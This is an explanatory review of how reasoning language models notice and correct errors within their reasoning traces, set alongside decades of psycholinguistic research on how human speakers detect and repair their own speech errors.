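# How and when reasoning models change course after noticing a problem

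## What happens between an error and a change of course

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The full text of that reasoning is called the trace. Partway through a trace, a model may miscalculate, contradict something it wrote earlier, or run into a question that has no answer. It may then write "Wait, that's wrong" and go back right away, go back hundreds of words later, or never go back.

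Why a model reaches one of these outcomes rather than another matters to anyone who relies on its answer or reads its traces to supervise it. Most of the research uses small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can examine both their full traces and the computation behind them.

### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far, the question included, and computes a large set of numbers, its hidden state. From the hidden state it derives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

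p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Generation does not remove earlier tokens, so a wrong digit at token 120 is still part of the input for token 5,000.

The model's internal computation at earlier tokens is just as fixed. In the usual design, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction called the causal attention mask (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025). The hidden state at token 120 therefore does not change, whatever the model works out at token 300.

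So a model can correct a mistake only by adding more text, as Diab (2026) observes in *Reviser*. The wrong step and its retraction both remain in the input and affect every later token. Text already written makes more text along the same line likely, a tendency called momentum below. But because the mistake remains in the input, the model can still notice it long afterwards.

Some models, however, can delete or revise tokens they have already written. Diab built a small experimental model with a delete action. When it had just repeated a token, it deleted the repeat with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87. Gat and colleagues fine-tuned a model to redraw tokens within a short window of recent text. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) describes how LLaDA2.1 can revise tokens it has already committed. LLaDA2.1 is a diffusion model, a type that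 fills in and refines a block of text over several passes. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models used in most of the research on changes of course cannot revise their earlier tokens.

### Five moments

We can divide this process into five moments, using a timeline adapted from research on how speakers repair slips of the tongue. The error is the point where the trace first goes wrong. The internal error signal is a pattern in the hidden state that differs when the preceding text contains an error. Stated doubt is a statement in the trace that something may be wrong. The change of course is the token where the model starts to backtrack, which means to retract, redo or abandon an earlier step. The repair is complete when the model has corrected the wrong step and everything that depended on it.

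Here is an invented example. A model has to price 17 boxes of 24 pencils at 5 cents a pencil.

| Token | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Error | The model writes "17 × 24 = 398"; the product is 408 |
| 121 | Internal error signal | Nothing visible; the hidden state differs from the one that "408" would have produced |
| 180 | Stated doubt | "398 looks a little low" |
| 310 | Change of course | "Let me redo the multiplication" |
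| 360 | Completed repair | "408 pencils, so the total is $20.40" |

The silent delay, from signal to stated doubt, is 180 − 121 = 59 tokens. The delay after the stated doubt is 310 − 180 = 130 tokens, during which the model works out the price of 398 pencils. The repair time is 360 − 310 = 50 tokens. Token 121 is about as early as a signal of a written slip can come, because the hidden state that selects token 121 is the first one with the slip in its input.

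The notice-to-change delay, the number of tokens between noticing a problem and backtracking, depends on where the count starts. Here it is 189 tokens from the internal error signal and 130 from the stated doubt. The "reflection delay" in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) is a different measure. It is the distance in the text between the first wrong step and the step that a model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, identifies as the first wrong one. It measures how accurately the model locates an error, and a model could score zero regardless of how long it took.

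Real traces seldom run through all five moments so neatly, and any of the four after the error can be missing.

The internal signal may be absent or too faint to find. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple classifiers to detect from the hidden state whether a trace ended in a wrong answer. The method worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B and much worse on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. When this type of classifier fails, a signal may still be present in a form it can't detect.

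Models often recover from an error without stating any doubt. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic slips such as "3 + 4 = 6" into reasoning about school word problems and let the models continue. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on the large model's output. In 55% to 78% of cases, these models gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in the trace. They corrected it openly in under 6%. In one case the trace concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The trace contains neither doubt nor a change of course, yet something like a repair appears after it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls fixes that the model never puts into words "silent error correction". Models differ a lot in how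 often they correct errors openly. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from the slip in 43% of the word problems and in 82% of a harder set.

A model can also detect an error without changing course. The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* tracked an error signal through reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the samples checked, the signal was strongest at an obvious mistake that the model never corrected. Even when a model does change course, it may not complete the repair. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) contrasts competition-maths traces in which Qwen3-8B fixes a local mistake and moves on with others in which it keeps revising long after useful progress has slowed.

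Whether a model has to express doubt before correcting an error seems to depend on the set-up. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) checks for recognition one step after the error and for correction one step after that. In those tests, no model corrected an error without first writing that it had found one. However, the silent recoveries in the DeepSeek models show that this order doesn't always hold.

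### What counts as a change of course

A model can switch methods or check its work without correcting an error. Suppose the model in the pencil example had multiplied correctly. If it then wrote "Alternatively, I could count in dozens", it would be trying another method even though the first one was sound. If it wrote "Let me double-check: 17 × 24 = 408, good", it would be doing a routine check. "Wait" or "Hmm" could introduce either of these as easily as a real retraction.

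Researchers draw these lines in different places. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has some of the clearest coding rules, which require the model to explicitly identify a flaw and change direction. Admitting a mistake or dropping an approach that doesn't work counts, but comparing two valid paths or just writing "however" does not. Even under these rules, pausing to re-read the problem counts, though on the five-moment timeline it is closer to stated doubt than to a change of course.

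*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a correction, a change of strategy or the exploration of an alternative path can be a sign of backtracking. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts answer checks separately, but it counts a backtrack whenever there is a dead end. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classifies steps by their purpose. It labels any step that tests an earlier result a "correctness repair action", including routine checks of results that were already correct.

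Counts of backtracks per trace can't be compared directly between studies that use different rules for identifying a backtrack. A looser rule yields more backtracks, and probably a smaller share of them are related to an error.

### Methods for finding the moments

Anyone can count the stated doubts and changes of course in a model's text, but the internal signal and the reason the model changed course when it did are not visible there. Five tools and terms recur in attempts to study them.

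A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the hidden state. In its usual form it multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the model unchanged.

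AUROC, the standard metric for a probe, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a trace with an error, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A planted error is a mistake that an experimenter inserts into a trace before the model continues it, like the "3 + 4 = 6" above. The experimenter knows exactly where to start measuring the delay before a change of course, which is rarely possible with naturally written traces. However, a model may treat a planted error differently from one it made itself.

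Steering means adding or removing a direction in the hidden state while the model writes, to see how its behaviour changes. Phan and colleagues used the common formula h′ = h + α·v, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change, with a negative α reversing it. They computed v by subtracting the average hidden state of one kind of run from that of another.

Resampling means generating many continuations from the same point in a trace and seeing how often they end the same way. If 90 of 100 continuations from token 180 of the pencil example went back to the multiplication, the model was already very likely to change course by then. If only 10 did, it was unlikely to go back even after stating its doubt. Researchers can also use resampling to look for the sentences that most influence the final answer, which the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning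 Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists as "thought anchors".

### Three things called noticing

When someone writes that a model "noticed" its error, they may mean that an outside classifier can detect the error from the model's hidden state, that the model's own later computation uses that information, or only that the model wrote down a doubt. These are not necessarily stages of one process, so each claim needs its own evidence.

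It is easiest to show that information about an error can be read from a model's activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted errors in chains of arithmetic and trained probes on small Qwen and Llama models, including Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. The probes detected the corrupted chains with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, but they performed at chance (0.47 to 0.53) in predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer.

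What a probe detects also depends on how it was trained. Goel and colleagues trained a probe to detect an error planted in the text, while Yuan and colleagues trained one to predict a wrong final answer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the second probe achieved an AUROC of 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone. A prediction that early may reflect a poor start more than any particular mistake, and it fits poorly with the idea that the model has noticed an error.

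A probe is also trained on labelled examples of what to look for, which the model may not have had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can detect something merely correlated with its target, and that later layers of the model may never use what the probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far what a probe uses differs from what affects the model's output, using a true-or-false task with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden state into thousands of component features and deleted small groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random groups flipped 1%.

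To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with that information. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model trained on a single number puzzle. They could stop it from checking its own answers by disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations* describes a case where two models contain the same information but only one uses it. A direction found in both an ordinary Llama model and the reasoning model derived from it produced backtracking only when researchers steered the reasoning model along it.

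Results from interventions on error signals seem to conflict, but the directions used were derived differently. Yuan and colleagues derived theirs from whole traces with right and wrong answers, and subtracting it during generation raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. The LessWrong experiment found a direction that strongly affected behaviour. At a high setting the model corrected itself where there was no mistake, and at a low setting it left "the capital of France is Tokyo" uncorrected. The LessWrong author had compared pairs of traces that differed in one altered number and kept only the 44% of pairs in which the alteration clearly raised the odds of words like "Wait", which selects for influence on backtracking. It also seems quite possible for a direction to control whether a model backtracks without improving its answers.

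A null result from steering is weaker evidence than a positive one. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found that steering had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage in the Pythia family, although probes could read the target information almost perfectly in all of them. Xun warns that a direction that works well for reading information from a model may work poorly for steering it, and leaves open that a different intervention would work.

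The silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found suggest that a model can use information about an error without writing any doubt. Goel and colleagues found no hedging from the four models that answered without a reasoning mode, and hedging in only 1% to 2% of outputs with the mode on. Yuan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

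A model can also express doubt when it has made no error. According to *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), the hidden states of reasoning models encode whether an intermediate answer is correct, yet the models still re-check correct answers. Hu and colleagues report that reflection while answering mostly confirms the answer the model already had. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) treat a written trace as output to analyse rather than a record of the computation, which seems the right default. The phrase "398 looks a little low" at token 180 might result from the signal at token 121, or the model might tend to write it after any multiplication. To find out, an experimenter would have to suppress the signal and see whether the phrase disappeared.

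## How people detect and repair their own speech errors

Psychologists were studying how people notice and repair their own mistakes long before reasoning models existed. Like these models, speakers can't delete a word once they have produced it, so they have to stop and add a correction. Researchers can use recordings to measure, in milliseconds, how long a speaker takes to stop after a mistake. They also have estimates of how long it takes to hear and understand a word, so they can argue about how the speaker noticed the mistake as well as when.

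### Levelt's 959 repairs

In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed 959 repairs that people made, unprompted, to their own speech. He had asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe 53 patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, clearly enough for a listener to draw each pattern from the recording. The speakers made about one repair for every three of the 2,809 descriptions, and individual totals ranged from 1 to 49.

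Levelt divided self-repairs such as "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue" (translated) into three phases. First, speakers monitor their speech and break off when they detect trouble. This speaker said "left" by mistake and continued for three more syllables before stopping. Next, speakers hesitate, often with an editing term such as "uh", "no" or "sorry". Finally, they make the repair itself. This speaker went back to "from" and replaced "left" with "pink".

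Only 399 of the repairs (42%) corrected an error, nearly always a wrong word. Another 290 (30%) were appropriateness repairs, in which the original words were true but vague or ambiguous, as when a speaker changed "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". In 236 covert repairs (25%), the speaker hesitated or repeated something but changed nothing, so nobody can tell what the trouble was or whether there was any. A "Hmm" in a reasoning trace is equally hard to interpret when no change follows it. In the remaining 34 cases, the speaker decided to say something else first, or the repair was too muddled to classify.

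Speakers treated errors and poor wording quite differently:

| | Error repairs | Appropriateness repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker breaks off inside the troublesome word | 23% | 7% |
| Speaker uses an editing term | 62% | 28% |
| Speaker starts afresh with new material | 8% | 44% |

The choice of editing term also depended on the kind of trouble. Of the 20 times speakers used "nee" (no) on its own, 17 were to correct a wrong word. They never used "dus" (so, thus) to correct an error, although it was the term they used most often to improve poor wording. "Uh" was by far the most common term overall, appearing in 30% of all repairs. When speakers used an editing term after a wrong word, it was "uh" in 70% of cases if they had broken off inside the word, 35% if they had stopped just after it and 21% if they had stopped later. So in speech, the editing term gives a rough clue to how long the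 speaker carried on after the error.

Speakers usually changed as little as possible when they corrected an error, and they kept to the grammar of what they had just said. Levelt found that a repair generally sounds right if "and" could join it to the original words, once the speaker's unfinished phrase is complete. "Did you go right, go left?" works as a repair because "Did you go right and go left?" is grammatical. "Did you go right, you go left?" sounds wrong, and so does "Did you go right and you go left?" Only nine of the 913 repairs he checked caused difficulty for this rule. He took this as a sign that speakers reuse the structure of their earlier words when they build a correction.

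### When speakers stop

The study's best-known claim, the main interruption rule, is that speakers stop talking as soon as they notice something that needs repair. Levelt allowed for a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds or less. If the rule is right, speakers should ignore grammar when they stop, breaking off in the middle of a phrase or even a word.

Levelt could hear where people stopped but could not measure when they noticed the trouble, so he tested the rule indirectly. When speakers ran on past the wrong word, they stopped at the end of a phrase in 66% of cases, compared with 58% at matching points in other utterances. They might have noticed the error earlier and finished the phrase anyway, which would break the rule, or they might have been more likely to notice errors as a phrase ended. To decide between these explanations, Levelt looked at speakers who had stopped right after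 the wrong word. These speakers had not talked on, so a habit of finishing phrases should have shown up less among them, but they stopped at the end of a phrase in 74% of cases. Levelt concluded that people listen to themselves more closely towards the ends of phrases.

He then compared every colour name in the descriptions with the actual pattern. Speakers had corrected 218 wrong colour names and left 254 uncorrected. They corrected about 15% of the wrong names that came well before the end of a phrase, but 57% of those that came last.

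Levelt found one exception to the rule. Speakers who have noticed trouble often seem to finish a correct word before stopping. When people stopped at the troublesome word, they cut it off partway through in 26% of cases. When they stopped at a later word, which had nothing wrong with it, they cut it off in only 13%. Speakers also tend to finish words that are merely inappropriate, as the table shows. Levelt's explanation is that breaking off a word signals to the listener that the word is wrong, so speakers avoid doing it to words that aren't.

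However, speakers also finished 77% of the words that really were wrong. Levelt assumed that in these cases they noticed the error only after finishing the word. This assumption makes the data fit the rule but isn't evidence for it, because he inferred when speakers noticed an error from when they stopped. Later timing tests suggest that people sometimes delay stopping until they have planned the repair, according to Gauvin and Hartsuiker's (2020) review, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*.

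### The perceptual loop

Levelt proposed that speakers notice their errors by listening to themselves with the same system they use to understand other people. He called this the perceptual loop. One of his speakers, describing a route through a pattern, said "to the ye..., to the orange node". According to the theory, the speaker starts with the message that the route leads to the orange node, then turns it into words, grammar and sounds, but selects "yellow" by mistake. The result is a set of instructions for the mouth, which Levelt equated with inner speech.

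The speaker's comprehension system can detect a mistake by two routes. On the inner route, it processes the planned word before the speaker says it, and on the outer route, it processes the spoken sound. Either way, the speaker works out what the words mean and compares that with the intended message. They can also check for errors in grammar or pronunciation. A large enough mismatch triggers an alarm in working memory, and the speaker can then decide to stop and rephrase.

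Levelt's main argument for the loop was economy. People can already spot mistakes in other people's speech, so there is no need to assume a second system for their own. He also thought that speakers have no access to the intermediate steps of choosing and assembling words. The long delays in his recordings also supported the loop, because it is hard to see why a checking device inside the process of choosing words would miss a wrong word and then catch it several words later. Levelt admitted that none of his findings was "remotely decisive".

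A reasoning model has an obvious counterpart to the outer route, since every token it writes becomes part of its input. A counterpart to the inner route would need some sign of the error before the model writes the wrong token.

### Evidence for the inner route

The strongest evidence that people check words before saying them comes from timing. Researchers measure the error-to-cutoff interval, from the start of the error to the moment the speaker stops, and the cutoff-to-repair interval, from that moment to the start of the correction. Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that hearing a word, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, cites interruptions only 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error, which is too soon for the speaker to be reacting to the sound of it. For example, a speaker who says "v- horizontal" has stopped almost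 as soon as "vertical" began. The correction can then follow without a pause, so the speaker must have had it ready.

In experiments by Nooteboom and Quené that Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe, the intervals between error and cutoff fell into two groups, one peaking at about 140 milliseconds and the other roughly 500 milliseconds later. The early and late groups do not seem to correspond to the inner and outer routes. If speakers had been catching the late errors by ear, they should have caught fewer of them when loud noise drowned out their voices, but they caught just as many.

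Other experiments with masking noise support the inner route more directly. Lackner and Tuller found that with the noise, speakers still detected 84% of errors in where they placed the tongue or lips, such as "t" for "k", compared with 92% when they could hear themselves. For errors in voicing, such as "p" for "b", detection dropped from 72% to 19%. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that speakers can also feel the position of their mouths and hear some sound through their bones, so much of the 84% may not depend on inner speech. But speakers detected errors faster with the noise, which fits the inner route well because a planned word is available before a spoken one.

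Motley, Camden and Baars looked for evidence that people suppress speech errors before saying them. They led participants into swapping the first sounds of word pairs, including pairs such as "tool kits", where the swap produces a rude phrase. Participants made fewer swaps on these pairs than on harmless ones. But their skin's electrical response, a sign of emotional arousal, was higher on the potentially rude pairs, even when they said the words correctly. They had apparently formed the rude phrase in their heads and stopped themselves from saying it.

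These results make it very likely that speakers can react to an error before they say it. Most of the debate since Levelt has been about whether they do this by understanding their own inner speech, which these results don't show.

### Conflict between competing words

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that people can detect speech errors from the conflict between competing words as they choose one. Someone who sees a picture of a cat activates features such as "animal", which dogs share, so the word "dog" becomes active along with "cat". Normally "cat" ends up much more active. If the two words are almost equally active, there is a good chance that the speaker will pick the wrong one. Conflict is greater the closer the words are in activation, and a large enough conflict counts as a sign of error.

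Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, calculate it from the activation A of the two leading words:

conflict = ln( 1 / |A(cat) − A(dog)| )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cat" has an activation of 0.90 and "dog" 0.10. The difference is 0.80 and the conflict is 0.22. If the activations are 0.52 and 0.48, the difference falls to 0.04 and the conflict rises to 3.22. The formula does not depend on which word the speaker meant. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares the mechanism to a smoke detector, which works without any information about what a fire is.

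Burgess and Nozari also used computer simulations to show how speakers could repair errors. The simulation selected the most active word at step 20 and checked again at step 25. If another word had become more active by then, it replaced the first. This repaired 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct words. Because only about 2% of words were errors, that meant fixing about 15 errors in every 1,000 words and spoiling about 18 correct words. Burgess and Nozari therefore allowed a replacement only when conflict had been above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.25, the simulation repaired 62% of errors, within the 50% to 65% range they cite for real speech, and replaced 0.7% of correct words. In every 1,000 words, it fixed about 12 errors and spoiled about 7 correct words. On this account, speakers let some errors through because catching more would mean replacing too many correct words.

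Much of the evidence for the conflict account comes from people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. If people detect errors by understanding their own speech, patients with poor comprehension should be bad at it. Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, found no significant correlation between comprehension and error detection in a group of patients, but a strong one between error detection and skill at producing words. Patients with weaker links between meanings and words caught fewer errors of meaning, while the strength of their links between words and sounds made no difference to how many of those errors they caught.

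Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a woman who had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech or other sounds, though her ears worked normally. She still tried to correct many of her pronunciation errors but ignored her errors of meaning. Other patients noticed mistakes in other people's speech but missed their own.

### Comparing speech with a prediction

Another group of theories borrows an idea from the study of movement. A person reaching for a cup uses a mechanism called a forward model to predict where the hand will end up, and corrects the movement if the hand strays. Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, argue that speakers predict the meaning, grammar and sound of their own words in the same way. The speaker who meant to say "orange" would have predicted a word that starts with a vowel. The "y" of "yellow" doesn't match,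 and the speaker can notice this without first working out what "yellow" means. The speaker adjusts for a small mismatch while still talking, but has to plan the utterance again if the mismatch is large.

There is good evidence that something like this happens for sounds. When Tourville and colleagues altered the vowels people heard themselves say, they shifted their pronunciation in the opposite direction, in some cases within about 100 milliseconds. It is much less certain whether speakers predict their choice of words this way. Nozari objects that a comparison needs two separate things. A speaker has both a motor plan for a sound and a memory of how it should sound, but Nozari knows of no evidence that people store one set of words for speaking and another for listening.

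Pickering and Garrod also object that the perceptual loop is too slow. By one estimate, only about 145 milliseconds pass between planning a word's sounds and starting to say it. In that time the speaker would have to understand the planned word, which alone takes at least 145 milliseconds, then compare it with the intended meaning and reformulate. Hartsuiker and Kolk's simulation of the loop reproduced the intervals found in real speech, but they had allowed it 250 milliseconds. Speakers could gain time by briefly holding back planned words, but then talking faster should make repairs harder, and people who talk faster actually repair more quickly.

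### The reply, and what could settle the question

Roelofs defends the perceptual loop by adding a step in which speakers compare what they had selected to say with what their comprehension system makes of their own words. Brain damage that spares comprehension but harms this comparison would produce a patient who understands other people but misses their own errors. Damage that affects only the perception of outside sound would produce a patient who has trouble understanding other people but still catches their own errors, because inner speech reaches the comprehension system by a more direct path. Roelofs also points to a study of 48 patients by Dean and colleagues that did find a correlation between comprehension and self-monitoring. He adds that the patients in the conflict studies corrected words they had already said aloud, so they may have noticed their errors by hearing them.

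The argument about hearing is hard to reconcile with the specific links to production skill that Nozari found. The added comparison step does answer the objection based on patients, but if the theory allows both good comprehension with poor monitoring and poor comprehension with good monitoring, patients of either kind are no longer evidence against it.

Nozari replies that Roelofs has abandoned the core of Levelt's idea, which was conscious listening to one's own speech. In a rejoinder, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) insists that the theory is defined by its use of the comprehension system, conscious or not. Some of the disagreement is therefore about labels. Both sides accept that people catch some errors by hearing themselves, and the substantive dispute is about the inner route.

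One way to distinguish between the theories would be to test which errors speakers notice first. If speakers compare their words with predictions, they should notice errors of meaning before errors of sound, because they settle a word's meaning first. Pickering and Garrod point out that the perceptual loop implies the opposite order, since a listener has to recognise a word's sounds before reaching its meaning.

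Bilingual speakers offer another test. Just after switching languages, people should catch more errors on the conflict account, because switching increases competition between words, but fewer on the perceptual loop account, because it makes comprehension harder. Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger compared the repair rates in *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, and the title suggests that their results support the conflict account.

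Brain imaging has been less helpful so far. Gauvin and colleagues expected errors to increase activity in a region used for hearing speech, but any reliable difference they found was a decrease. Roelofs considers the overall pattern too complicated to count against his theory. Nozari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single correct theory, because choosing a word and controlling the tongue are such different tasks that speakers may well check them in different ways.

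### Errors that speakers leave uncorrected

People leave many of their speech errors uncorrected. In Levelt's recordings, speakers corrected 218 of the 472 wrong colour names (46%). Gauvin and Hartsuiker give higher correction rates for a collection of everyday slips that Meringer published in 1908: 70% to 80% for sound errors and 50% to 63% for wrong words. However, Meringer wrote down what he heard from memory, and uncorrected errors are probably easy to overlook, which would inflate these rates. Levelt's count is more reliable because he checked every colour name against the pattern.

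Levelt called the other 46% the chance of detection, which assumes that everyone who noticed a wrong colour corrected it. Some speakers may have misread the colour, so they said what they meant and had no error to notice. Others may have noticed the error and decided that it wasn't worth correcting. The increase from 15% to 57% towards the end of a phrase could likewise occur if people noticed errors equally well everywhere but were less willing to go back and correct them in mid-phrase. Researchers who count corrections in a model's trace face the same problem.

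People can detect an error without repairing it. Nozari describes a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz in which people with aphasia rejected a word they had just said, without offering another, after 38% of their errors of meaning and 8% of their errors of sound. These patients knew the word was wrong but apparently couldn't find the right one.

Nozari's group asked people to type dictated words and report whether they had made a mistake. When the typists couldn't see what they had typed, they were almost as aware of their errors as when they could, but they tried to correct far fewer of them. Someone counting only corrections would have concluded that the typists were missing most of their mistakes.

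The experimenters also recorded a dip in the brain's electrical activity that usually accompanies errors. The dip appeared even when typists were unaware of having made a mistake, much as a probe can find an error signal in a model that writes nothing about the error. A later brain response appeared only when typists knew they had made a mistake. In 10% to 20% of the cases where typists went back and corrected a letter, they were unaware of any mistake.

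## Whether speakers stop at once or wait until a repair is ready

Psychologists disagree about when speakers who notice an error stop talking. According to Levelt's main interruption rule, they stop as soon as they detect the error. The rival hypothesis is that they keep talking until at least part of the repair is ready. Waiting helps them avoid a silence, but they may say more that is wrong before they stop.

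### What each hypothesis predicts

Nobody can observe the moment of detection in ordinary speech, so researchers test the hypotheses on the two intervals they can measure. Let D be the time from the error to its detection, S the time it takes to stop speaking, and P the time it takes to plan the repair. Levelt assumed that speakers start on the repair only once they have stopped. In that case:

error-to-cutoff = D + S

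cutoff-to-repair = P

If speakers wait until the repair is completely ready, the planning time moves from the second interval to the first:

error-to-cutoff = D + P (or D + S, if planning is quicker than stopping)

cutoff-to-repair = 0

Hartsuiker and Kolk proposed a compromise in *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001), which describes their computer model of the perceptual loop. In the model, detecting an error starts both the stopping of speech and the planning of the repair at the same time. The error-to-cutoff interval is still D + S, but the pause shrinks to P − S, or to zero if planning finishes first. This change let the model reproduce how speaking fast shortens both intervals.

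The table works through an easy and a hard repair. *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2019) gives 150 milliseconds as the model's basic setting for S. The other numbers are invented, including the 100 milliseconds between the error and its detection.

| | Easy repair (P = 120 ms) | Hard repair (P = 400 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, then plan | Stops after 250 ms, pauses for 120 ms | Stops after 250 ms, pauses for 400 ms |
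| Stop and plan in parallel | Stops after 250 ms, no pause | Stops after 250 ms, pauses for 250 ms |
| Plan, then stop | Stops after 250 ms, no pause | Stops after 500 ms, no pause |

When a repair is easy, the timings don't show whether speakers plan it in parallel or wait until it is ready before stopping, because they are the same in both cases. When a repair is hard, speakers pause longer if they plan in parallel and stop later if they wait.

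Some early support for stopping at once came from word length. If speakers finish a wrong word only because they haven't yet noticed the error, they should finish short words more often than long ones. Brédart found this pattern in a collection of 1,225 repairs, and Gauvin and Hartsuiker count it in favour of Levelt's rule. Length made less difference when the word was inappropriate rather than wrong, which fits Levelt's view that speakers finish such words for the listener's benefit. But a long word also gives the speaker more time to prepare a repair before it ends, so speakers who waited until a repair was ready would also finish short words more often.

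### Repairs that follow without a pause

Blackmer and Mitton published the first timings of repairs in spontaneous speech. Their paper, *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (1991), covers 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. They report that many corrections followed the cutoff faster than any existing theory allowed. They concluded that people can plan a correction while still talking, and that the main interruption rule does not fit the timings.

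Later studies counted the repairs that had no pause. Plug and Carter (2014), in *Timing and tempo in spontaneous phonological error repair*, collected corrected mispronunciations from recordings of Dutch conversations, interviews and meetings. One speaker said "vruch-" and went straight on to "vluchtmiddel" (means of escape). After excluding repairs with an "uh" in the gap, they had 349, of which 56 (16%) had no gap between the cutoff and the repair.

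To provoke speech errors, Nooteboom and Quené had 57 Dutch-speaking students read tongue twisters such as "water rapper roeper wallen" as fast as they could, three times from a screen and three times from memory. The students corrected about 1,160 of their slips. Repairs that began the moment the speaker stopped, with no gap, were more common than expected from the rest of the distribution. In the second of two experiments, roughly 8% of repairs to the first consonant of a word had no gap, compared with 2% of repairs to a consonant in the middle.

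A gap of zero means that the speaker had at least the beginning of the repair ready before stopping. In those repairs, then, the speaker did not wait until after stopping to start planning. The gap is weaker evidence of how the speaker prepared the repair. A repair may start with words the speaker has just used, as in "to the ye..., to the orange node", and repeating "to the" gives the speaker time to find "orange". A gap of zero also doesn't show how long the speaker had been ready, since the gap is the same whether the correction was available 10 or 300 milliseconds before the cutoff.

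A gap of zero between stopping and starting the repair doesn't show that the speaker put off stopping, because the repair may have been available very quickly, as Nooteboom and Quené acknowledge. They favour the conflict account of error detection, in which the correction is the runner-up in the competition between words, so the speaker need not assemble it from scratch.

A second paper, *Testing a theory of repairing segmental speech errors*, examined this idea using data from 230 Dutch speakers. Before each target pair of words, the speakers saw other pairs that primed them to swap the first consonants. The priming should have made both the right words and the swapped ones unusually active, so speakers should have been able to retrieve the right words quickly after a swap. Among errors that speakers cut off early, the repair was immediate in 35 of 233 cases (15%) after the expected swap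 and 3 of 55 (5%) after other errors. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few cases it was not statistically significant.

Among errors that speakers cut off late, only 6 of 151 repairs (4%) were immediate. This counts against the simplest form of the waiting hypothesis, which predicts that speakers who keep talking longest should be the most ready to make the repair. Plug and Carter found the same tendency in spontaneous speech, where speakers who had completed more of the wrong word were less likely to correct it without a pause.

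Nooteboom and Quené explain the late cases by late detection, arguing that the right word has faded by then and takes longer to retrieve. They had earlier found that cutoffs fell into an early and a late group, so they treated errors with a cutoff within 432 milliseconds as detected early and the rest as detected late. However, a speaker who detects an error early and then waits would also stop late, so a late cutoff isn't proof of late detection. Plug and Carter point out that this sorting relies on the main interruption rule, which may be wrong. They also found no sign of two groups in their own recordings. It seems just as possible that when a repair is hard to find, speakers keep talking for a while and then have to pause anyway.

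### How long stopping takes

Speakers may not choose all of the delay before a cutoff. In the tongue-twister experiments, the time from error to cutoff ranged from close to zero to about a second, and was most often a little under 200 milliseconds. Nooteboom and Quené think that speakers had detected most of these errors in inner speech, but that stopping takes longer than starting to speak, so the speaker has already begun the wrong word by the time the command to stop takes effect.

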